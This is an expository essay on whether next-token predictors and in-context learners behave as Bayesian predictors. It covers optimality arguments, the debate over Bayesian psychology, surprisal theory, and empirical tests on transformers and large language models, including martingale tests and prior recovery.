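Take any network that forecasts the next token, and let $q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability it gives to $x_t$ after the tokens before it. Multiplying the forecasts along a sequence of $T$ tokens gives

$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

By the chain rule of probability, $Q$ is a distribution over sequences, and the network's forecasts are its conditional probabilities. Now suppose the data come from $Q$. As we saw, the expected log loss is lowest for a predictor whose forecasts match the true conditional probabilities. Here those are the network's own forecasts, so the network is optimal for $Q$. The only thing this proof requires of the network is that its forecasts at each step sum to one, so the result also holds for a network with random weights. (In contexts that $Q$ makes impossible, every forecast is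 equally good, so those contexts exclude nothing either.)

For example, someone who commits the gambler's fallacy expects tails after a run of heads. A predictor with this bias might forecast heads with probability $(n-h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, which is 1/12 after ten heads in a row. This is absurd for coins, but it is optimal at every step for an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". After each draw, someone returns the ball and adds another of the opposite kind. Ten heads in a row leave one heads ball and eleven tails balls, so the probability of drawing heads next is exactly 1/12.

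"Optimal for some distribution" therefore excludes nothing. The claim can rule out some behaviour once we restrict the task family. If the source must be a coin with unknown bias $\theta$, the first forecast is the prior mean $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$, and the forecast after one head is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]/\mathbb{E}[\theta]$. The second is never lower than the first, because the variance of $\theta$ cannot be negative. The gambler's forecast falls after a head, so no prior over coins can justify it.

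### Optimal for some prior over a fixed family

Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how much content remains when the family is fixed but the prior is free. Call a predictor admissible if no other predictor does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Wald's complete class theorem, in its simplest form, assumes that there are finitely many tasks, that losses have a lower limit, that predictors may randomise, and that the set of achievable losses includes its own boundary. Under these conditions every admissible predictor is optimal for some prior. For any predictor that is optimal for no prior, there is another that is optimal for one and does at least as well on every task and better on some. (With squared error or log loss, randomising brings no benefit, so that assumption costs nothing.)

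The proof is geometric. With $k$ tasks, each predictor is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses $L_1, \dots, L_k$. Randomising between two predictors gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex set. An admissible predictor lies on the lower edge of this set, where a flat surface can touch the set without cutting into it. The surface has non-negative coefficients, and rescaling them to sum to one turns them into a prior $\pi$ for which

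$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i L_i(q) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i L_i(r)$$

for every other predictor $r$.

Before any toss of the 0.3 or 0.6 coin, every forecast from 0.3 to 0.6 is optimal under squared error for some prior. For example, 0.51 is optimal if the 0.6 coin has probability 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 is not optimal for any prior, because 0.6 has lower expected error whichever coin is in use. Requiring one prior to account for all contexts rules out much more. A first forecast of 0.45 implies a fair bag, so the forecast after heads, heads, tails has to be 0.51. If a network gave 0.45 and then 0.36, the first forecast would match the fair bag and the second the lopsided bag, but no single prior would account for both.

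With infinitely many tasks, the theorem needs further conditions, such as a compact family of tasks and losses that vary continuously across it. Without these conditions, some admissible predictors are only limits of optimal ones. In one-dimensional regression with a single example at $x = 1$, estimating $w$ as $y$ is admissible under squared error, but no proper prior makes it optimal. Ridge regression approaches this estimate as the prior variance grows without limit.

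For a fixed family, then, calling a network "optimal for some prior" means little more than that no other network does better on every task. A reasonably good network could meet that condition even if the prior explains nothing about its behaviour.

### The dispute over Bayesian psychology

Psychologists had this argument first, about the human mind. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love attacked what they called "Bayesian fundamentalism". Their main complaint, as Hahn (2014) summarises it in *The Bayesian boom*, was that most Bayesian models of thinking are not constrained by measurements of the environment or by data about mental processes. They also considered Bayesian inference itself conceptually trivial, a kind of vote counting.

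Bowers and Davis took this criticism further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that almost any behaviour comes out as nearly optimal. If the data had been different, they wrote, a different Bayesian model would have supported the same conclusion. They also pointed out that optimal and good solutions lead to similar behaviour, so data that fit the first usually fit the second too. The same problem arises with networks, because any well-trained network is close to the optimum on typical inputs.

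In 2013, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* that researchers can often apply several probabilistic models to one task, only some of which fit the data, and that some published fits depend on unprincipled choices made after the fact. The choice of tasks creates a similar problem, because a collection of successes is weak evidence if the failures are left out. Noah Goodman and colleagues published a reply in 2015 that defended such models as relevant and robust.

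The main reply to Bowers and Davis came from Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They say that Bayesian modellers are not usually trying to show that people are optimal. Since the problem fully determines the optimal solution, a Bayesian model is in effect a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and experiments can refute it. The Bayesian framework as a whole is not falsifiable, but neither are its rivals. Someone building a neural network model of the mind is also free to choose an architecture, a learning procedure, starting weights and a training set, and these choices are harder to see than a stated prior.

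Griffiths and colleagues accept that a claim of optimality needs strong constraints, and they cite work that has them. In 2006, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how people predict everyday quantities. They estimated the distributions from real data and derived the optimal predictions directly from them.

Both sides use Dennis Norris's model of reading as an example. People recognise common words more easily, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. Many other models include the logarithm only because it fits. Norris explained it by using a word's frequency as its prior probability, which Griffiths and colleagues count as a success for the Bayesian approach. Norris had written that the model's behaviour follows entirely from the assumption that readers are nearly optimal, but Bowers and Davis (2012) object in a further reply that he needed another assumption to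 match how people decide whether a string of letters is a word.

The reply is right that a specific model can fail. But its author can always replace a failed prior with one that fits better, so the charge depends on what the author does after the failure. Griffiths and colleagues call a framework unproductive if its models need continual patching and yield few successful new predictions. The two sides therefore largely agree on the standard but disagree about how well the framework has met it. The disagreement has continued, and *The myth of the Bayesian brain* attacks the approach in similar terms, as increasingly elaborate mathematics that never quite matched the biology.

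Hahn makes a useful distinction between vague models and flexible ones. Anderson's Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories is flexible. After $n$ objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new category is

$$\frac{1-c}{(1-c) + cn},$$

where $c$ is a parameter that the modeller may choose. After ten objects, this probability is 0.47 for $c = 0.1$ and 0.09 for $c = 0.5$. Any given value yields definite predictions, and when Pothos and colleagues compared the model with its competitors, some of the competitors did better. Hahn's other examples leave no parameter to choose. In experiments of the 1960s, people drew poker chips from bags whose contents the experimenter had fixed, and Bayes' rule gave the right answer directly.

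Imposing the prior and the likelihood in this way removes most of the freedom, though not all of it. *The Bayesian brain* describes how researchers tested people's judgements about urns by fitting the formula

$$\text{response} = \alpha \log \frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid B)} + \beta \log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)},$$

where $x$ is the marble, $A$ and $B$ are the urns, and the response is the log-odds for urn $A$. Bayes' rule requires $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Both were below 1, $\beta$ only slightly, so the prediction failed. The cost on changing one's mind, described earlier, then makes a weak reaction optimal after all. That looks like exactly the kind of rescue that Bowers and Davis complain about. However, the cost changes only $\alpha$ and still requires $\beta$ to be 1, so it cannot explain the small shortfall in $\beta$. The rescued model remains open to refutation, though less so than the original.

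### A parallel in the study of reading

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, makes the charge against a theory that already uses next-word predictors. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of reading a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

$$d(u \mid c) = -a \log q(u \mid c) + b(c).$$

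Here $d$ is the difficulty of word $u$ in context $c$, $q$ is a language model, $a$ is a positive constant, and $b$ is a baseline that may depend on the context. If we may choose $q$ freely, we can set

$$q(u \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(u \mid c)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-d(u' \mid c)}},$$

and the theory then holds exactly, with $a = 1$. Suppose three words can follow a context and their difficulties are 1, 2 and 3. The formula gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and surprisals of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, each 0.59 below the difficulty. If the first word had been the hardest and the third the easiest, swapping their probabilities would have fitted just as well. (A mild technical condition ensures that the result is a proper distribution over finite texts.)

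Cotterell compares this to an old objection to natural selection. If "fit" just means "reproduces a lot", then "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. Philosophers of biology answered by defining fitness as an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce. This tendency depends on the organism's body and surroundings, so biologists can study it without counting offspring. Surprisal theory similarly needs a restricted family of language models and a rule for choosing among them that does not use reading times.

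In Cotterell's view, researchers had such a rule for two decades without stating it. They took $q$ to be the distribution that produced ordinary text, and estimated it from a corpus. This implied that language models should predict reading times better as they become better models of text. The prediction was risky, and it appears to be false. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that larger transformers predict reading times better only up to a point, after which the fit gets worse. Later studies found the same with other model families and corpora. One reply is that the middle layers of large models still match reading times well, but Cotterell points out that this does not rescue the claim about the models' overall accuracy. He also allows that a different corpus, such as recorded conversation, might still show that the rule is right.

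Cotterell argues that surprisal theory needs an account of what $q$ represents, even if, in terms of Marr's levels, the theory only specifies what the mind computes and need not describe a mechanism. If $q$ represents the reader's own expectations, we need a way to find out what those are without using the reading times.

Experimenters who train networks on synthetic data are in a much better position, because they don't need to infer the distribution from behaviour. But they have several distributions to choose from, and they can still choose one after looking at the network.

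### What the network studies fixed in advance

The following table separates these choices for five studies. The third column includes choices that researchers made, or may have made, knowing earlier results.

| Study | Fixed by the design | Chosen with results in view | Fitted to the networks | Off-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Both optimal predictors | Which predictor applies on each side of the threshold | Nothing in either predictor | Yes: new tasks, and tasks between training tasks |
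| Wurgaft and colleagues | Both optimal predictors and their losses | The restriction to these two, the starting point of the analysis, and one adjusted program size | $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, separately for 72 combinations of settings | Not for the fitted forecasts |
| Piotrowski and colleagues | The exact beliefs and the rate of decay | The idea that attention adds up separate updates | No decay rate | No |
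| Cagnetta and Christensen | Both optimal predictors and the data each requires | The family of linear maps | Nothing in the theory | Yes: new topics |
| Feder and Urbanke | The exact predictor for every source | Possibly the extra layers and training for harder sources | Nothing in the exact predictor | Yes: relabelled and changing sources, and unfamiliar coins |

Raventós and colleagues could not adjust either predictor, but their design did not determine which of the two a network would resemble. The networks would have been optimal under one of the two references if they had all memorised or all generalised. They could still match neither predictor, and between 64 tasks and the threshold they did not closely match either one.

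Wurgaft and colleagues derived the same two predictors from the design, but kept only these two because they had already found that the networks' behaviour moved between them. They acknowledge that other predictors are possible in principle. For example, one that always outputs the average describes a regression network very early in training, but soon describes it much less well than the other two. They also list using settings where two predictors explain most of the behaviour as a limitation. This is the problem of task selection that Marcus and Davis described. Core Francisco Park and colleagues had found four predictors in networks trained on Markov chains. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their account to extend to that case, but did not test this.

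A hypothesis suggested by some of the data can still be wrong about the rest. Piotrowski and colleagues took the idea of adding up separate updates partly from the attention weights, but one of the detailed relations they derived from it failed at the first two positions.

Cagnetta and Christensen fitted nothing to their networks, but they chose linear maps knowing what they had to explain, because Wurgaft and colleagues had already described the early generalising phase in the urn task. The theory is therefore tested by the quantities they derived, such as the independence of the early phase from the number of topics. They tuned for low loss on the training topics, without using agreement with the theory. This tuning could still have slightly improved the agreement, because the specialised predictor is by definition the one with the lowest loss on those topics.

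Feder and Urbanke come closest to fixing everything in advance, because the family and the prior determined the reference in all four of their tests. But they could still vary the network. Where two-layer networks fell short of the reference, they reported larger networks with more training, which came closer. Changing the network until it matches the reference is less worrying than changing the reference until it matches the network, but it weakens the conclusion from "transformers approximate this predictor" to "sufficiently large and well-trained ones do". We also can't tell from four successful tests whether they tried others.

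When a coin's bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 in the middle of a sequence, the network adapted faster than the exact predictor. Feder and Urbanke could easily have assumed that the network had a prior in which coins occasionally change, which would have made the faster response optimal. But no coin changed during training, so only the behaviour to be explained could have justified that prior. It is reassuring that they kept the original reference and reported the discrepancy.

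### Few parameters and many conditions

Wurgaft and colleagues defend their formula by noting that it has three parameters, whereas the method of Park and colleagues, which fits every weight separately, would often need 900 or more.

This is a good defence against the suspicion that they could have fitted anything, but the comparison overstates how much the formula explains. The weights in a single training run change smoothly, so they are not hundreds of independent facts. If each run follows an S-shaped curve, two numbers describe it: the time of the switch and its steepness. Eleven runs then supply about 22 numbers. Fitting those with three parameters is still a considerable achievement, though much less of one than the ratio of 900 to three suggests. The formula also needs three parameters for each of the 72 combinations of settings, or 216 in total.

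The number of parameters is also an unreliable measure of flexibility. The sign of $\sin(ax)$ has one parameter, yet a suitable $a$ reproduces any pattern of pluses and minuses at the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. What a formula rules out is more informative. In the formula discussed here, whenever the memorising predictor has the lower training loss, evidence for it can only accumulate, so its weight must rise throughout training. A network that moved steadily from memorising to generalising would refute the formula, whatever the values of the formula's parameters. It therefore matters whether the networks above the threshold of Raventós and colleagues were really moving away from the memorising predictor.

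Testing many conditions helps more than having few parameters, as long as the reference stays the same across them. Suppose six wrong references each have one chance in ten of matching a network in a given condition, independently of one another. A researcher who picks a reference after seeing the behaviour will find a match 47 per cent of the time. If the same reference must match in three independent conditions, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the researcher can pick a new reference for each condition, the chance of a match in all three is about 10 per cent.

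Using the memorising predictor for some numbers of tasks and the generalising one for others is a choice of the second kind, unless something specifies in advance where each applies. The formula does this once its parameters are known, which is its main advantage over noting which predictor fits. But the form of the formula was also a choice. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that it needs all three parameters, but they did not show that a different three-parameter formula, such as a generic S-shaped curve in the logarithms of training time and number of tasks, would fit worse.

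The formula's hardest test so far was to give the time of the switch with 256 and 512 urns, and it only partly succeeded. Wurgaft and colleagues found that $\beta$ falls exponentially as the network's internal layers get wider, so a further test would need little new theory. One could estimate that decline from some widths, calculate $\beta$ for another, and then, before training a network of that width, predict when it will switch.

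## Inferring the prior from the network's behaviour

The studies discussed so far start with a reference distribution and compare a network with the best predictor for it. One can also start with the network's forecasts and ask which prior over tasks would produce them. Such a prior may not exist, because every predictor is optimal for some distribution over whole sequences, but only some are optimal for a prior over coins or regression tasks.

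### When forecasts imply a prior

The probability a predictor gives a sequence is the product of its forecasts for each outcome, and the predictor is exchangeable if reordering a sequence never changes that probability. For example, the predictor that allows every coin forecasts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14 = \frac1{12}$, and heads, tails, heads a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac12 = \frac1{12}$. The gambler's predictor, which favours tails after a run of heads, gives these sequences probabilities of 1/8 and 1/6, so it isn't exchangeable.

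Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor is exchangeable for sequences of every length, there is a prior $\pi$ over coins for which the probability of any sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,\pi(d\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is a coin's probability of heads. The predictor's forecasts are then exactly those of a Bayesian with that prior, whether or not anything inside the predictor represents it. The theorem also covers other kinds of data, with a prior over distributions instead of coins.

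The sequence has to be extendable without limit. Suppose an urn holds two balls, one marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and we draw both. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no prior over coins produces these draws, because any prior that makes heads and tails equally likely gives two heads a probability of at least 1/4, and the urn never gives two heads.

### The martingale property

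Exchangeability is laborious to check directly because a long sequence has a huge number of possible orders, so researchers often test one of its consequences, the martingale property. This property requires a predictor's current forecast to equal the average of its forecasts after one more toss, when the predictor itself generates that toss.

After one head, the every-coin predictor forecasts heads with probability 2/3. If the next toss is heads, the forecast rises to 3/4, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 1/2. The average is

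$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac23.$$

A simulated toss contains no new information about the coin, so on average it shouldn't change the forecast. The gambler's predictor fails this test. After one head, it forecasts a 1/3 probability of heads, but its average forecast after another simulated toss is 5/12.

The rules of probability alone guarantee that any predictor's forecast of one particular toss, such as the hundredth, passes a test of this kind. The martingale property can fail because it compares the forecast for the next toss with the forecast for a later one.

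Passing the test doesn't establish exchangeability. Suppose a predictor starts at 0.5 and always moves halfway towards the last outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. A head takes it to 0.75 and a tail to 0.25, so the average is still 0.5, and the same holds at every later step. But it forecasts 0.375 after a head then a tail and 0.625 after a tail then a head, whereas any prior over coins would give the same forecast for both orders.

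### Testing language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used coin tosses, normally distributed numbers, and short texts about patients in which a disease was more common among those with a certain symptom. They specified in the prompt what kind of distribution the data came from and that the draws were independent.

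For coins and numbers, the researchers gave the model 20, 50 or 100 observations and had it generate 200 continuations, either half as long as the data or twice as long. One test compared the averages of the first and second halves of each continuation. Another compared the products of neighbouring values with the products of values further apart, which would reveal a change in how strongly the values depend on each other. They then checked whether the results lay within the range that an exact Bayesian predictor produces.

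With 50 coin tosses and short continuations, most models stayed within that range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With long continuations, models fell outside it more often. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other comparisons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient texts, also failed there.

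Falck and colleagues also tested the models' uncertainty. The average of a continuation is an estimate of the coin's bias, and if a model is Bayesian, the spread of these estimates should roughly halve when it gets four times as many observations. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations of coin tosses are weak evidence for this, since small errors accumulate. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about 63 per cent of 100-step continuations would contain an error. The failures on normally distributed numbers are more informative because they occurred in short continuations, but they show only that the forecasts match no reasonable prior over independent draws. The models were trained on web text, where the order of a list often matters, so a good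 predictor of web text might give some weight to order even when the draws are described as independent.

### Replies and later tests

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) replied that a model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as an exact Bayesian. Suppose the right forecast is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.4 for the other. The two forecasts average to the right one, and using either order alone adds only 0.03 bits to the expected loss. They prove that the expected loss for a random order is always the loss of the averaged forecast plus an extra loss from using a single order.

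They measured the total for two Qwen2.5 models after mixing a small uniform component into the forecasts. After 256 symbols, the smaller model's loss exceeded the Bayesian loss by 0.020 bits for coins and 0.039 bits for a four-symbol source. The larger model's excess was about half as large.

By that point almost any sensible rule makes similar forecasts, so Chlon and colleagues also examined short contexts. After four symbols from the four-symbol source, the smaller model was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies. However, raw frequencies are a weak baseline because they give unseen symbols no probability. When the add-one rule replaced them, the difference almost disappeared. That rule is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior, whereas the reference used by Chlon and colleagues adds one half to each count. The models' forecasts are thus close to Bayesian forecasts,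 but they barely indicate which of these two priors fits better.

The most recent test used networks trained to make decisions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. In theory, a transformer trained to predict the best arm from a record of earlier choices should learn to do the same. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three kinds of bandit.

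A Bayesian's choice in the simpler bandits depends only on how often each arm was chosen and its total reward. Sorting the record by reward, or replacing an arm's rewards with others that have the same total, should therefore not affect the choice. Both changes affected the networks' choices in every test. When the researchers removed the architecture's sensitivity to order, sorting no longer mattered, but replacing the rewards still did. These effects are real but may be small, since 5,000 records per test are enough to detect even a small effect.

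The martingale test requires a network that also predicts rewards. A network trained to predict the best arm and its reward failed every time, but an exact Bayesian with the same training could fail too. Suppose arm A's reward is always 0 or always 1, with equal probability, and arm B's is always 0.5. The probability that A is best starts at 1/2. If the simulated choice is A, the simulated reward is 1, because A is best only when its reward is 1, and the probability rises to 1. If the choice is B, the simulated reward is 0.5 and the probability stays at 1/2. After one step, the probability therefore averages 3/4. A network trained to continue records of Thompson sampling doesn't have this problem, and it failed all but two of its tests. It performed almost as well as Thompson sampling in one kind of bandit, so Chen and colleagues warn that good decisions do not show that a network samples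 from a posterior.

### Recovering beliefs from a network's own continuations

If a network's forecasts of coin tosses do imply a prior over the coin's bias, one can estimate that prior by having the network generate many long sequences, each from an empty prompt, and recording the frequency of heads in each. By de Finetti's theorem, the long-run frequency of heads behaves like the bias of a coin drawn from the prior, so the distribution of the recorded frequencies approximates the prior. If the prompt contains some tosses, the distribution approximates the posterior given those tosses.

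This method is called predictive Monte Carlo. The every-coin predictor would produce frequencies of heads spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the predictor that knows only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins would produce clusters near 0.2 and 0.8. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) first tried the method on a transformer trained on coins of every bias. They generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each. The frequencies were close to uniform when the prompt was empty, and closely followed the exact posterior when the prompt contained 5 heads in 32 tosses.

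The researchers then trained small transformers on limited sets of tasks in three families:

- **Urns** with 12 kinds of ball. The estimate of the task is the frequency of each kind in the completed sequence.
- **Linear regression** with vectors of eight numbers. The experimenter supplies new inputs, the network generates the outputs, and least squares recovers the vector.
- **Markov chains** with ten symbols. Here the order of symbols matters, but a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman plays the role of de Finetti's. It applies if a sequence's probability depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other one, and if every symbol keeps recurring. The estimate is the table of these transition frequencies.

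With few training tasks, the recovered priors matched the training-task distribution in all three families. On prompts from training tasks, the recovered posteriors matched those of the memorising predictor, though less clearly for Markov chains. As task diversity increased, the posteriors moved towards those of the generalising predictor. At intermediate diversity, they moved towards the generalising predictor's posteriors early in training and towards the memorising predictor's later. The method therefore reproduces the task-diversity threshold and the transient generalisation that other researchers had found by comparing forecasts.

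Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing forecasts can miss differences between posteriors. Suppose a regression task has two coefficients and one noise-free example, with inputs 1 and 1 and output 1. Under a normal prior, the best estimate is 0.5 for both coefficients. Under a prior that makes exactly one coefficient nonzero, the pair is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the average is again 0.5 for both. For a new example with inputs 1 and −1, the average prediction is 0 under both priors, although the output under the second prior is always 1 or −1.

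Predictive Monte Carlo uses only the network's forecasts, since it generates the continuations from them. Its advantage is that it uses full forecasts, not just averages, over many longer contexts. In the urn experiment, the recovered posteriors revealed the change from memorising to generalising, but comparing forecasts on prompts of 16 draws did not.

The method is valid only if the network's forecasts are at least approximately exchangeable, or meet the corresponding condition for Markov chains, and Aswadi's team did not verify this. They rely on their results agreeing with known priors and posteriors. Such agreement is convincing, but it can't be checked for a network whose prior is unknown. Tests of weaker conditions on TabPFN, a transformer that predicts entries in tables, have been inconclusive because they require so many continuations. It is also unknown whether the method works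 on large language models.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies a related method to GPT-4. The model makes an estimate from some data, that estimate is used to generate the next data, and the process repeats. If the model draws each estimate at random from its posterior, the estimates eventually follow its prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that sample in this way from models that answer deterministically. Suppose a model with a uniform prior estimates a coin's probability of heads from one toss per round. If it always answers with its posterior mean, every estimate will be 1/3 or 2/3, and we would wrongly infer that its prior allows only those two values.

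### What behaviour leaves open

Even perfectly Bayesian behaviour may not reveal the prior. Ridge regression's predictions depend on the noise variance and the task variance only through their ratio, $\lambda$. A ratio of 0.25 could mean noise of variance 0.25 and tasks of variance 1, or noise of variance 1 and tasks of variance 4. The networks of Raventós and colleagues output a single number for each query, so if a network matches ridge, testing it could not distinguish these two possibilities. Testing a network that outputs a full distribution would distinguish them, because more noise makes the predicted distribution wider.

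The loss can hide the prior too. Since certainty is the best forecast under absolute error, the output shows only which side of one half the probability lies on. For decisions, Chen and colleagues write the probability of choosing $a$ after data $D$ as

$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int K(a \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta,$$

where $K$ is the rule that turns a known task into a choice. An agent that chooses arm A over arm B 60 per cent of the time might follow Thompson sampling with a posterior probability of 0.6 that A is best. Or it might have a posterior of 0.9 and a rule that picks the better arm only 62.5 per cent of the time. The designers of a network know its training loss, which helps, but they don't know what rule the trained network effectively follows.

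Contexts that nobody tests also leave the prior open. The table compares the uniform prior with an equal mixture of two particular coins.

| Context | Every coin equally likely | Coins of 0.211 or 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two heads | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three heads | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 55 heads in 100 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The forecasts agree exactly in every context of up to two tosses. In general, the probability of $n$ heads in a row is the average of $\theta^n$ under the prior. These averages determine the prior if we know them for every $n$, but any finite number of them leaves other priors possible.

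The martingale test is even less informative about the prior, because Bayesian predictions pass it whatever the prior. Falck and colleagues note that replacing their uniform prior with one strongly biased towards tails changed the range of acceptable results by only about 0.0001. Yet after 25 heads in 50 tosses, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 0.50 under the uniform prior and 0.42 under the biased one.

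### Inferring on some contexts and predicting others

We can answer the objection that inferring a prior from a network's behaviour is circular by testing the prior on contexts that we did not use to infer it. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.50 before any toss and 0.68 after one head. If we assume that its prior contains two equally likely coins, their probabilities of heads must be 0.2 and 0.8. If we instead assume a symmetric beta prior, it must be slightly less concentrated around one half than the uniform prior. Both priors fit the two forecasts exactly and have no free parameters left. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the two-coin prior implies a forecast of 0.80 and the beta prior one of 0.55, so the network's forecast in this one new context can rule out at least one of them.

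The new contexts must be ones in which other priors that fit equally well would imply different behaviour. Held-out results from the same range of conditions, like those of Wurgaft and colleagues, may not include any such contexts.

Aswadi's team ran experiments that allow such a test. Given an empty prompt, their regression network trained on eight tasks appeared to have a prior concentrated on those eight. Bayes' rule then implies the memorising posterior for any prompt, including one from a new task. The recovered posterior matched this prediction on prompts from the training tasks, but on a prompt from a new task it matched neither the memorising posterior nor the generalising one. The team could not determine whether the network stops updating that prior by Bayes' rule on unfamiliar prompts or its continuations there no longer reveal its posterior. The urn network trained on eight tasks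 passed the same test, since its posterior was close to the memorising one even for a new urn.
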